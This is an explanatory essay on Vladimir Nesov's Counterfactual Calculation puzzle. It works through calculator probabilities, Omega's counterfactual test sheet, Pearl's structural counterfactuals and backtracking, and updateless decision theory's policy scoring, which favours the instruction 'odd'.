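# What to answer for a counterfactual world in which your own answer is blocked

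## The problem: a test, an unreliable calculator and a blocked answer

Counterfactual Calculation is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote about decision theory on the online forum LessWrong, posed it in 2011. An agent taking a test reads an answer off a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes. It must then say what answer should go on its test sheet in the worlds where the calculator gave the opposite reading and anything the agent writes there doesn't count. The agent has good evidence for one answer, and the puzzle is whether it should use that evidence to choose the answer for those other worlds.

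Many readers thought the answer was obvious, but some said "even" and others said "odd". Several asked what it could mean to write on a test sheet in a world that never happened. Much of the disagreement in the 188 comments came from people solving slightly different problems, so the setup needs a careful explanation.

### The test and the calculator

The test question is whether Q is even. Q is a complicated formula that evaluates to a natural number, and the agent can't work out its value, or even its parity, by hand. Nothing about the formula makes either parity more likely, so the agent starts by giving each a probability of 50%.

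That 50% is a prior, meaning a probability the agent holds before it takes some observation into account. The parity of Q is already a mathematical fact, which a strong enough mathematician would know, whereas a coin in the air could still land either way. Uncertainty about a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out is called logical uncertainty. For filling in a test, it behaves much like uncertainty about a coin.

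In this report, capitalized Even and Odd mean the true parity of Q, while "even" and "odd" in quotation marks mean the answer shown on a display or test sheet.

Now the calculator. It is old, it accepts the formula, and it displays a parity, which is correct 99% of the time. Its errors are random, and Nesov allowed that they might even come from quantum randomness. So the machine doesn't have a fixed blind spot for certain formulas. The same agent could type the same Q on the same occasion and get a different reading, which is exactly what the rest of the problem needs. Before the agent presses the last key, there are four cases, as far as it can tell:

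| True parity of Q | Display | Calculator | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | right | 49.5% |
| Even | "odd" | wrong | 0.5% |
| Odd | "odd" | right | 49.5% |
| Odd | "even" | wrong | 0.5% |

Each figure is the 50% for the parity multiplied by 99% or 1% for the calculator. (Only two of these cases are mathematically possible, since Q has just one parity. The agent doesn't know which two.)

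The display reads "even". That eliminates the two cases with "odd" on the display, and what remains gives

P(Even, given "even") = 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99.

This 99% is the agent's posterior, its probability after taking the observation into account. The agent writes "even" on its own sheet, and nobody in the discussion disputed that answer.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for every observation it might make. "Write whatever the display reads" is a policy, and so is "write 'even' whatever the display reads". The expected utility of a policy is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a correct sheet counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, then under the prior, copying the display has an expected utility of 0.99 and always writing "even" has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that has just read "even" writes "even" under both policies,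 which differ only in what it would have written if the display had read "odd".

### What Omega asks for

Omega, a stock character in decision theory, now appears. It is a trustworthy predictor that knows what the agent would say in a given situation and acts on that knowledge. Omega asks the agent to consider the counterfactual in which the agent typed in the same formula on the same occasion but the display read "odd". Omega will fill in the test sheet in that counterfactual, and the agent has to tell it what to write.

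The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, such as what would have happened if nobody had ever colonised the Americas. Nesov used the word for the hypothetical situation itself, and when readers asked which world he had in mind, he replied that a counterfactual is an event, not a particular world. "The display reads 'odd'" is a description, and Omega acts in every possible world that fits it. The problem arises only because the agent can't give one instruction for the worlds where the calculator made an error and another for the worlds where it worked, so the same answer goes on the test sheet in all of them.

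The counterpart is the agent as it is in those worlds, and the instruction is what the agent tells Omega. The counterpart has typed in Q and read "odd", and it presumably has an opinion about what to write. In Nesov's statement of the problem, the counterpart's actions don't count. In Tyrrell McAllister's version, which is easier to picture, Omega blocks the counterpart from writing its answer. The two versions are equivalent because in both, the instruction alone determines what is written on the counterpart's sheet.

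Several misreadings came up often enough that Nesov had to rule them out, and each of them changes the problem.

One was that the counterfactual might contain a different sum, but Q is the same formula everywhere, so whatever answer is correct on the agent's sheet is also correct on the counterpart's. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of "even". The agent has only a calculator reading to go on and doesn't know the parity of Q, so, as Nesov told one questioner, it can't use that parity to sort the worlds into those where Q is "the same" and those where Q is "different".

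Another was that Omega produces the "odd" reading itself. One reader saw that the right answer would then depend on how Omega did it. If Omega swapped the word on the display, the new reading would carry no information about Q, and the agent should stay with "even". If Omega instead repaired a fault inside the machine, and the repaired machine then read "odd", the agent should say "odd". In Nesov's problem, Omega touches no calculator and interferes only with the sheet. The counterpart's display reads "odd" because the calculator produced that reading, perhaps correctly and perhaps not.

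Omega also doesn't mark the test or correct a bad instruction. If the agent tells it to write "even", it writes "even" whatever the parity of Q.

The most persistent confusion was about who talks to whom. Omega asks its question only on the "even" side and writes only on the "odd" side, and no message passes between the two sides. On the "odd" side, Omega predicts what the agent would have said if the display had read "even" and someone had asked it the question, and writes that answer. Nesov remarked that a janitor could do the asking on the "even" side just as well. The agent there only needs to trust the account it hears, and somebody has to be good at prediction only on the "odd" side.

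One reader debated the problem with Nesov for some time before discovering why they disagreed. The reader had assumed that Omega behaves the same way on both sides, so that each version of the agent dictates the other's sheet. Nesov thought this variant was elegant, but he had posed a different problem, in which Omega comes every time the display reads "even". Omega's arrival is therefore no evidence that this particular reading was a mistake.

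The discussion also produced a version without uncertain arithmetic. A coin lies loose in a sealed box. The agent shakes the box, puts it down, and points a scanner at it that is usually right but sometimes, at random, wrong. The scanner reads "heads". The question is what Omega should write on the test sheet in the counterfactual where the coin landed the same way but the scanner read "tails". Nesov saw no relevant difference from his own case. He suggested that one could put Q in the box and count a person typing on a calculator as part of the scanner. The coin does make it easier to accept that the agent may go on treating both outcomes as possible even though the coin has already landed.

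### Why the other sheet should matter

A reader asked why anyone should care what Omega writes in a situation that didn't happen, and why they shouldn't just answer "whatever". Nesov replied by pointing to an earlier problem of his own.

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Paying brings no benefit in the actual world. But Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would pay $100 on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would have done, and it doesn't lie.

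With the coin on the table, paying looks absurd. Before the toss it looked excellent. An agent that refuses on tails expects to gain nothing, and an agent that pays expects

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

An agent that had heard about the deal beforehand could have committed itself to paying, for instance by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Nesov's agent can't do this because it learns of the deal only after the coin has landed. Nesov also ruled out two other reasons to pay. Omega will never come back, so the agent can't treat the $100 as an investment in future rounds. And the coin lands tails in almost every branch of reality, so there are few copies of the agent in other branches collecting the money.

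In the comments, a supporter of paying asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega told them they would have received $10,000 if they had been the sort of person who hands over $100. Anyone in that position would wish they had been that sort of person, the supporter argued, and being that sort of person means paying when the time comes. An opponent replied that the coin had already landed, so nothing the agent did now could raise its chance of getting $10,000. The two disagree about whether to judge the choice from before or after the toss, though they seem to agree on the facts.

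Another reply was to imagine a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the agent has a chance p of meeting No-mega and a chance 1 − p of meeting Omega, then being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better as long as p is below about 33%, so the case for paying depends on which predictors the agent might meet. But this is a weak criticism of Nesov's problem, which stipulates that Omega is there and how it behaves, and it is weak against the calculator problem for the same reason.

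The reader who had asked about "whatever" objected that the reward in the mugging depends on what the agent would do in another situation, whereas Nesov had explicitly ruled out any influence by the counterpart. Nesov did rule that out, but the agent can still influence the counterpart's result. The counterpart's mark depends on what the agent would say after reading "even", just as the money on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

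The two problems are hard for different reasons. In the mugging, everyone knows what would help the agent on the heads side, but it requires paying, and it's unclear whether the agent should. Instructing Omega requires no such sacrifice. The agent's own sheet already reads "even", and nothing it says will change that, so it has no selfish reason to shortchange its counterpart. As long as it cares at all about passing the test in the "odd" worlds, it wants the correct answer on the counterpart's sheet, but it has no settled view of which answer is correct.

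Three competing decision theories apply to cases like these. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) uses its current beliefs to choose the act with the best expected effects. One that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) uses its current beliefs to choose the act that would be the best news. One that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and sticks to it whatever it observes, though the policy may prescribe different acts for different observations.

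### The pull of "even" and the pull of "odd"

The argument for "even" is short. The agent is 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same number in the counterfactual. So the counterpart's calculator has most likely made an error, and the agent should use its one chance to correct the answer there. A reader who argued this way called the problem easy and asked what there was to miss.

People reason like this all the time, and they are usually right to. Someone who has looked up a train time, for example, will correct a friend who remembers it differently. One would think that what a person knows stays true when they start talking about somebody else's mistake.

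The counterpart, however, sat the same test with the same formula and calculator, and its reading was just as trustworthy as the agent's. It is 99% sure that Q is Odd. Left alone, it would have written "odd", and an agent that followed the same rule everywhere would have wanted it to. One commenter, who favoured "odd", added that it would be better still to leave the matter to the counterpart, which ought to have the same effect. On this view, an agent that instructs Omega to write "even" overrules a counterpart with equally good evidence only because Omega happened to ask the agent. Instructing "even" also does badly as a general practice, since by the prior the agent and the counterpart together turn in a correct sheet 99% of the time under the instruction "odd" and only 50% of the time under "even".

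The agent can accept this second argument without doubting its own reading. It is still 99% sure of Even, and it was right to put "even" on its own sheet. The instruction "odd" is uncomfortable because the agent seems to be asking Omega to write down something the agent firmly believes to be false.

Nesov had no doubt that the correct answer was "odd". He thought anyone familiar with UDT should see this at once, and he described finding the solution as an exercise. He had expected somebody to post a careful updateless analysis early and was a little annoyed when nobody did, though he conceded that including one himself might have prevented some of the confusion.

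He wanted to understand the discomfort. He distinguished observational knowledge, which comes from looking at a calculator display, from logical knowledge, which comes from thinking the matter through. He wrote that after a glance at the display, there is a very clear sense in which the result becomes known. The agent can act on it, build on it, and forget where it came from. Yet when Omega asks about the "odd" worlds, the same knowledge seems to be no good. Why should it work throughout the agent's own possible worlds but fail in a counterfactual?

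Nesov knew that the updateless approach has a short answer, which is that an observation never gives the agent knowledge in the full sense. It only guides how the agent bets in situations where it has made that observation. He thought this was fine as a method for choosing the instruction but didn't resolve the intuition, because it didn't explain what people have when they think they know the result. It also raised a worry about logical knowledge, because thinking also happens in a fallible head at a particular time. If a calculator reading can lose its force in a counterfactual, then perhaps some of what people regard as logical knowledge can too, and Nesov asked under what conditions that would happen.

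## What the agent may believe about Q in the other world

The case for "even" depends on the belief that Q is almost certainly Even in the counterpart's world too. But an agent can assign this a probability of 99%, 50% or 1% without making an arithmetic error. The question "how likely is Even in the worlds where the display reads 'odd'?" has several meanings, and the answer depends on what the agent holds fixed when it imagines those worlds.

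### Two readings and four ways to count them

The problem contains two calculator readings, the agent's "even" and the counterpart's "odd". The agent has to decide which to treat as evidence about Q.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest here in terms of odds. The odds of Even are the probability of Even divided by the probability of Odd, and they start at 1 to 1. An "even" reading is 99 times as likely if Q is Even as if Q is Odd, so it multiplies the odds of Even by 99. An "odd" reading divides them by 99.

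| Readings counted as evidence | Odds of Even | Probability of Even |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's "even" | 99 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Neither | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the counterpart's "odd" | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |

The bottom line also follows from the four cases that the agent faced before it pressed the last key. Two of them have "odd" on the display, and among those

P(Even, given "odd") = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.495) = 0.01.

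The two figures of 50% match by coincidence. If the agent had pressed the key twice and read "even" both times, ignoring every reading would still give 50%, but counting all three would give odds of 99 × 99 / 99, or 99 to 1, which is a probability of 99%.

These percentages are the agent's credences (degrees of belief), not shares of the "odd" worlds. Q has the same parity everywhere, so "even" is the correct answer in all of those worlds or in none of them, and a credence of 1% means the agent is nearly sure it is none. One participant in the discussion built this into a formal model, in which the calculator's 99% was a share of worlds and the 50% for Q was the agent's ignorance of a fact common to all of them. Nesov preferred to let the agent count worlds of both parities as possible, since for all it knows either kind could be real.

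### Changing the display and keeping Q

The agent can't find its answer by updating a second time. After it reads "even", it assigns zero probability to its own display showing "odd", so it can't update on that event. It needs another way to build the counterfactual.

In *Structural counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) represents a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes. Some variables are background conditions, whose causes lie outside the model. A diagram of the calculator case needs only two nodes, Q and the display, with an arrow from Q to the display. A background variable records whether the calculator works on this occasion. The display shows the parity of Q if the calculator works and the opposite parity if it doesn't.

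Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps, which for the calculator go as follows:

1. Abduction. The agent uses what it actually saw to revise its beliefs about the background. After "even", there's a 99% chance that Q is Even and the calculator worked, and a 1% chance that Q is Odd and the calculator erred.
2. Action. The agent deletes the equation for the display and replaces it with the plain statement that the display reads "odd". This cuts the arrow from Q.
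3. Prediction. The agent works out everything else from the altered model. Nothing that happens to the display can affect Q, so Even keeps its 99%.

The third step relies on the rule that a variable keeps the probability the real evidence gave it unless it is an effect of the thing being changed. Rosen (2017), in *Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with an example adapted from Alexander Balke and Pearl. A crow is in the yard 60% of the time. A cat called Bastet usually goes outside when the crow is there and rarely does otherwise. Somebody notices that Bastet is indoors, which raises the probability of the crow's absence from 0.4 to about 0.87. To work out what would have been true if Bastet had been outside, Pearl's method intervenes to put her there, which leaves the probability of the crow's absence at about 0.87. If somebody had really seen her outside, the same model would put that probability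 at about 0.02.

Rosen's version includes an argument between two observers. One says that if Bastet were outside, she and another cat would be chasing each other. The other objects that in that case the crow would have been there too, and it would have kept the second cat indoors. Balke and Pearl thought that the objector had confused a supposition with an observation. The forum's dispute over "even" and "odd" is similar. Supporters of "even" set the display to "odd" and leave Q unchanged, while supporters of "odd" reason from the display back to Q.

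Skipping the abduction step gives 50%. The agent sets the display to "odd", cuts the arrow from Q and forgets that it read "even", which leaves only the prior. One commenter first treated the "odd" display as a fictional observation with the link to Q intact, which gives 1%, and then made what they called a U-turn and cut the link. But it's hard to see why an agent should discard its own reading to reason about a world in which Q is the same number. The proposal suits the different question of what someone should expect of Q if they planned to tamper with the display before anyone had used the calculator.

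Statisticians recognise these as different kinds of question. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives an example in which X is a random number with mean 0 and Y is X plus random noise. Someone who learned only that Y was 3 would estimate X at 1.5. Someone who planned to set Y to 3, without observing anything, would expect X to be 0. If someone observed that X was 1 and Y was 2, and then asked what X would have been had Y been 3, Pearl's method would answer 1. In the calculator case, Q corresponds to X and the display to Y, so the matching figures are 1%, 50% and 99% respectively.

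English grammar marks part of the difference. Pearl notes that most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." In the first sentence, the speaker takes Oswald's innocence as new evidence and keeps the known fact that Kennedy died. In the second, the speaker reruns history without Oswald's shot, and Kennedy may well live. An agent that wonders whether it has misread its own display can correctly say both "If this reads 'odd', Q is probably Odd" and "If this had read 'odd', Q would still have been Even."

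### Keeping the past or revising it

Pearl's method has a drawback here, because it makes the display read "odd" by breaking the connection between the calculator and its screen. In the altered model, there's still a 99% chance that the calculator worked, but the display shows the wrong parity. The counterpart in Nesov's problem has an ordinary calculator that produced "odd" by its usual, unreliable process.

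Philosophers have long faced the choice between breaking a law and changing the background. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors explain that the laws and starting conditions of a deterministic world settle everything that happens in it, so for an event to have gone differently, either the laws must have failed or the starting conditions must have been different. The philosopher David Lewis took the first option, holding the past fixed and imagining a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws just big enough to bring about the event. Pearl replaced the miracle with his edited equation, which also leaves the past unchanged.

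Philosophers call the alternative backtracking. The reasoner keeps the laws in force and changes the causes of the event. Rosen's second observer was backtracking when they inferred a crow from an imagined cat.

One difficulty with backtracking is that there may be several ways to change the causes. To get Y to 3 in the example above, we could raise the noise from 1 to 2 and leave X at 1, raise X from 1 to 2 and leave the noise alone, or split the change between them. The choice affects anything else that depends on X. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' example, a third variable, Z, would be 3, 4 or 3.5 depending on how the causes change. Their general method therefore needs a measure of how close two sets of background conditions are, and they leave the user to choose one.

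The calculator allows only two ways to backtrack, since the display changes if exactly one of its causes changes:

- The agent keeps the parity of Q and changes whether the calculator worked. The 99% case, in which Q is Even and the calculator was right, becomes one in which Q is Even and the calculator erred. The 1% case becomes one in which Q is Odd and the calculator was right. Even keeps its 99%.
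- The agent keeps the calculator's performance and changes the parity of Q. The 99% case then becomes one in which Q is Odd and the calculator was right, and the probability of Even drops to 1%.

So an agent that backtracks can defend either answer. But the 1% obtained this way is suspect, because a formula with a settled value couldn't have had a different parity. The boxed coin could have landed the other way, but that version of the problem stipulates that it didn't. An agent that has to change as little as possible about the actual situation should change the calculator and stay at 99%.

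A supporter of "odd" can start from the agent's prior, before it has read anything, instead of from the actual situation. Nesov's counterfactual is just the event "the display reads 'odd'", so the agent can ask how probable Even is given that event under its prior. The answer is 1%, and the agent never has to suppose that a number changed its parity. One reader defended this approach on the grounds that a counterfactual world is defined by the absence of the actual observation, so the agent shouldn't carry that observation into it. That is a reasonable rule for working out what the counterpart believes, but it's less convincing as an account of what the agent believes, since the agent doing the reasoning has already read "even".

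The choice of what to hold fixed matters more than the labels. Lewis's framework evaluates a counterfactual by looking at the closest worlds in which the supposition is true, and *closest* can mean different things. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it. Most people would say that the bottle would still have broken if the second person hadn't thrown. But somebody could rank the worlds so that, in the closest one without the second throw, neither person throws and the bottle survives. A Lewis-style model can therefore backtrack too, if its measure of closeness allows it.

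### What would have to change in the calculator

One reader thought that the answer depended on how Omega produced the "odd" reading. In Pearl's terms, the reader was asking which part of the model Omega had altered. If Omega only swapped the word on the display, that is Pearl's action step, and the probability of Even stays at 99%. If Omega made a repair that changed "even" to "odd", the original reading must have been wrong, and the probability of Even is 0. If Omega introduced a fault that changed "even" to "odd", the original reading must have been right, and the probability of Even is 1.

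The reader concluded that the question was confusing because it didn't specify where the two worlds diverge. That would be a good diagnosis for an ordinary counterfactual, in which something has to make the worlds differ. Nesov replied that nobody had altered either part, attributing the whole difference to the calculator's own randomness.

*What is a counterfactual*, an introduction to Pearl's method on LessWrong, points out that a counterfactual about a game of chance has to specify whether the players get the same die roll or a new one. If the calculator gets the same roll and the same Q, it displays "even" again. So the counterpart must have had a different roll, and the agent needs to know how that roll was chosen.

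Suppose the roll was free to come out either way, and the agent learns that it gave "odd". This amounts to pressing the key a second time. The agent starts from 99% for Even, and

P(Even, given "even" and then "odd") = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

A second reading contradicts the first only about 2% of the time, so a contradiction would be surprising, and the agent would be right to lose its confidence.

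Now suppose the agent asks about a roll that gives "odd" because it wants to know about such rolls. It would have considered an "odd" reading whatever the parity of Q, so it has learned nothing about Q. One commenter objected that the other world was picked for having the opposite answer. Another considered the two-press calculation and rejected it because an imagined reading isn't an additional observation. Both objections seem right for Nesov's problem, because Omega describes a possibility and asks about it rather than reporting the result of another trial. So 50% is hard to justify as a belief about Q alone.

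### A 99% chance of helping 1% of worlds

The same 50% can come from a source other than belief. One commenter who favoured "odd" looked at how many worlds the instruction would affect. The agent is 99% sure that Q is Even, in which case writing "even" helps the counterpart. But if Q is Even, the display reads "odd" in only 1% of all worlds. There's a 1% chance that Q is Odd, in which case writing "even" does harm, and it does so in 99% of all worlds. In numbers, compared with the instruction "odd",

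expected benefit of "even" = 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

expected harm of "even" = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

The products are equal, and they also appear in the two-press calculation, which is why that calculation came out at 50%. There, the factors of 1% and 99% measure how strongly a second reading counts against Even. The commenter used them to measure how many sheets the instruction reaches. The arithmetic is the same either way, but on the commenter's interpretation the agent can stay 99% sure of Even and still regard the two instructions as equally good.

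The commenter broke this tie by appealing to risk aversion. Saying "odd" will very probably spoil the sheet in a small fraction of worlds, while saying "even" carries a small risk of spoiling it in nearly all of them. A risk-averse agent will prefer the near-certain small loss and say "odd". An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either answer.

This is a fragile argument for an answer that Nesov thought was clearly correct. If the agent were slightly more confident in its own reading than in the counterpart's, perhaps because it had also done part of the sum by hand, the products would favour "even", and only a strong enough aversion to risk would make "odd" the better answer again. The commenter had noticed that the instruction takes effect far more often if Q is Odd, but still started the weighing from a credence of 99%, which is the agent's credence after seeing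 "even".

### How people answer such questions

Psychologists have found that people keep the past fixed in some contexts and revise it in others. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested 47 undergraduates on a question with the same structure as the agent's. They first taught the students a causal system of four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C can each cause D, though a hormone may sometimes be present without its usual causes. The students had to pass a test on this system before continuing.

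Each student then made 56 judgments. Some were about an unknown mouse, for example how likely it is to have hormone A if it doesn't have B. Others were about five particular mice whose hormones the students could see. One mouse had all four hormones, and the students had to say how likely hormone A would have been if hormone B "had been observed to be absent instead of present". A is a cause of B, as Q's parity is a cause of the display, so this resembles asking how likely Even would have been if the agent had read "odd".

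For this mouse, the students mostly judged the other hormones more likely to be present than they had for an unknown mouse, so the actual facts carried over into the counterfactual, but only in part. One of the two best-fitting models has a number called stability, which measures how much weight a person gives to the actual case when imagining the alternative. It runs from 0, where the person ignores the actual case, to 1, where they carry over everything they inferred from it about the background. The median was 0.264, and the students varied widely. For 20.8% of them, the best fit was a model in which people ignore the actual case.

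When this model is applied to the calculator, a person with a stability of 0 would give Even a probability of 1%, the same as somebody who counts only the "odd" reading. A person with a stability of 1 would give it 50%, since the model treats the second reading as a new trial of the calculator. At the median stability of 0.264, the probability of Even starts at 0.264 × 0.99 + 0.736 × 0.5, or about 63%, and falls to about 1.7% after an "odd" reading. This suggests that the typical student, reasoning as the model assumes, would say that Q is very probably Odd.

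Applying an experiment about hormones to this problem is a big stretch. Rehder and colleagues asked only what somebody might have *observed*, which invites people to revise the causes, and didn't test counterfactuals in which someone intervenes on a hormone. Their models also left much of the variation between individual students unexplained. And people may be less willing to revise the value of a formula than a mouse's hormone levels. Still, the results make it less surprising that a forum of intelligent people split over Nesov's question, since it is common both to infer from "the display reads 'odd' there" that Q is probably Odd there and to refuse that inference.

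### Which number should govern the instruction

An agent could accept the 99%, the 1% and the prior of 50% as correct answers to different questions and still not know what to tell Omega. For an ordinary bet on the parity of Q, it should use 99%. The instruction differs from such a bet because it takes effect in 1% of worlds if Q is Even and in 99% if Q is Odd.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues think that keeping the past fixed and revising it, which is called backtracking, suit different tasks. They quote the philosopher James Woodward, who recommends backtracking for diagnosis, or working out how the past would have had to differ, and keeping the past fixed for questions about what causes what. Instructing Omega is a different task, in which the agent has to choose an act whose only effects are in worlds that its evidence has excluded. A theory of counterfactuals can determine what the agent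 should believe about those worlds without determining how much weight they deserve.

The agent must also decide which probability to start from when it weighs the two instructions. If it starts from its 99% and allows for the number of worlds affected, they tie. If it starts from the prior of 50%, as it must when it scores whole policies, "odd" wins by 99 to 1.

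## Scoring each instruction as a policy

An agent that follows updateless decision theory weighs the two instructions using the prior of 50%, although it has read "even" and trusts its reading. This follows, despite looking like wilful ignorance, from how the theory describes a decision.

### The agent as a function

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as an algorithm, S. Its input X contains all its memories and everything it has sensed, and its output Y is its decision. To choose well, the agent has to work out what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output.

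The most direct consequence is that every program that runs S on input X receives Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, with the agent's algorithm running somewhere inside it, so an agent that cares about the universe cares about how that program runs. A decision can also matter where nobody runs S, because if another algorithm always gives the same output as S on the same input, settling what S returns also settles what the other returns. An accurate predictor contains such an algorithm, so the agent's answer after reading "even" can determine what Omega writes where the display reads "odd".

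The agent usually doesn't know which program describes its universe, so Dai gives it a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. In the simplest case, this amounts to a probability for each program and a utility for each run. The agent also can't deduce every consequence of its output, so it relies on a subroutine that assigns probabilities to those consequences, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". He didn't say how it would work and listed it as an open problem. In the calculator case, the agent needs it only for the 50% probability of Even.

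Dai's agent never revises the probabilities on its list. If a program never runs S on input X and doesn't depend on the answer in any other way, every choice has the same result in that program, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero. Keeping the probability matters when a program never shows the agent X but contains a predictor who works out what the agent would do on seeing X.

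Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a short program of this sort, except that Omega asks for the money on heads, not on tails as in Nesov's version. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads". On tails, it runs a predictor that works out what S would return for "heads". S's output for "heads" therefore affects the agent's balance whichever way the coin lands, and paying has the higher expected value, as before. The predictor needn't be perfect. With $100 to pay and $10,000 to win, paying is better as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

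An agent like this can still learn from experience, which Dai illustrates with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores the predictions, so the agent does best on average by stating the true frequencies. The best policy always divides the number of red balls left by the total number left, so it starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball. In Dai's sample run the first three balls were red, red and white, and the predictions went from 0.5 to 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429, the same numbers that Bayes' rule gives.

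The agent reaches this answer without updating. It uses its prediction for the input "one red ball so far" only in the orderings that begin with red, so changing that prediction changes the score only in those orderings. The next ball is red in four-ninths of them. The agent therefore counts only the worlds that fit its evidence, because its output for that input has no effect in the others. This holds in most situations, and in those UDT agrees with ordinary updating. They differ when somebody acts on a prediction of what the agent would do on an input it never receives.

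They can also differ when there are many copies of the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a coin toss that determines how many copies of you there are. On tails, one copy wakes in a red room. On heads, one copy wakes in a red room and an astronomical number wake in green rooms. You wake in a red room. If you reason as though you were a copy picked at random, you'll be almost certain of tails, because nearly every copy sees green on heads. An updateless agent bets as if the chance were 50%, since its policy for red rooms governs one copy either way. Yudkowsky admired the theory but couldn't yet say what belief this behaviour corresponded to. In the calculator problem too, the scores below rank policies and are not credences about Q.

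Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating, and claimed only to have understood it and restated it more clearly. Nesov didn't think the idea was very new. He saw it as ordinary expected utility maximisation, applied to a whole strategy instead of a single act.

### Choosing the whole map at once

The agent in Dai's first version considers one input at a time. Dai had assumed that finding the best output for each input separately would produce the best overall strategy. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010) gives an apparent counterexample.

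Two copies of an agent, which run the same code and want the same thing, each have to choose A or B. One receives the number 1 as input and the other receives 2. They earn $20 between them if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one. A copy that considers only its own output has to guess how the other's output will vary with it, and nothing in the situation connects A with 1 rather than with 2. If both copies reason alike, both may well choose A and earn nothing.

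In UDT1.1, Dai's repair, the agent chooses a complete map from inputs to outputs and then looks up the output for the input it received. Two of the game's four possible maps earn $20: "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, both copies choose the same map. The copy with 1 then says A and the copy with 2 says B.

Tyrrell McAllister thought the original version could win this game too. He wrote down a mathematical intuition on which the first copy expects $20 from A and the second expects $20 from B, so the first picks A and the second picks B. Nesov called this cheating, since a suitably rigged intuition can make an agent choose anything. McAllister then worked through the cases and showed that every intuition meeting three conditions leads to a win. The intuition had to assign certainty to one outcome, be correct about that outcome, and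 be correct about what would have happened if one copy had answered differently. But two intuitions met these conditions, one for each winning arrangement, and Nesov saw no reason why an agent should be certain of either. Nesov's objection seems the stronger argument, because McAllister's agent must be certain in advance which arrangement will occur, while an agent that chooses a whole map needs only a rule for picking one.

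The repair doesn't change the answer to the calculator problem. The counterpart's own writing has no effect, so there aren't two choices to coordinate, and both versions of UDT recommend the same instruction. Version 1.1 is still easier to use here because scoring complete policies shows which worlds each point comes from.

### The score of each policy

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. For UDT1.1, f stands for a map from inputs to outputs, and E for one complete account of how all the programs on the list might run. U(E) is the utility of that account, and M(f, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would run that way if the agent implemented f. For any given f, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of a map is then

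EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every E. The agent finds the map with the highest score, called f*, and when an input X arrives it returns f*(X). The scoring doesn't depend on any input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility. In the original version, M takes a single input and a single output instead of a map, and the agent repeats the calculation for each input it receives.

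To apply this to the calculator, we have to fill in each part:

- **Inputs.** Either the display reads "even" and someone puts Omega's question, or the display reads "odd".
- **Outputs.** After "even", the agent writes an answer on its own sheet and gives an instruction, which makes four combinations. After "odd", it writes an answer that doesn't count, so that entry in the map can't affect the score.
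- **Programs and utility.** In one program the calculator works, and in the other it makes an error. The agent gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.01. A correct sheet is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, so U(E) is the total weight of the programs that end with a correct sheet.
- **Mathematical intuition.** Q has the same parity in both programs. Once f is fixed, only two accounts are possible, one in which Q is Even throughout and one in which it is Odd throughout. M gives each of them 0.5.

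Two policies, g and h, both write "even" after reading "even", but g instructs Omega to write "even" and h instructs it to write "odd".

Under g, every sheet in every world says "even". If Q is Even, both programs end with a correct sheet and U is 1. If Q is Odd, neither does and U is 0. So

EU(g) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50.

Under h, suppose first that Q is Even. The working calculator displays "even" and the agent writes "even", which is correct. The faulty one displays "odd" and Omega writes "odd", which is wrong. That makes U 0.99. If Q is Odd, the working calculator displays "odd" and Omega correctly writes "odd", while the faulty one misleads the agent into writing "even". U is 0.99 again, and

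EU(h) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99.

The same totals come from adding up the four kinds of world by their prior probabilities:

| True parity of Q | Display | Prior probability | Sheet under g | Sheet under h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 0.495 | "even", correct | "even", correct |
| Even | "odd" | 0.005 | "even", correct | "odd", wrong |
| Odd | "even" | 0.005 | "even", wrong | "even", wrong |
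| Odd | "odd" | 0.495 | "even", wrong | "odd", correct |
| **Score** | | | **0.50** | **0.99** |

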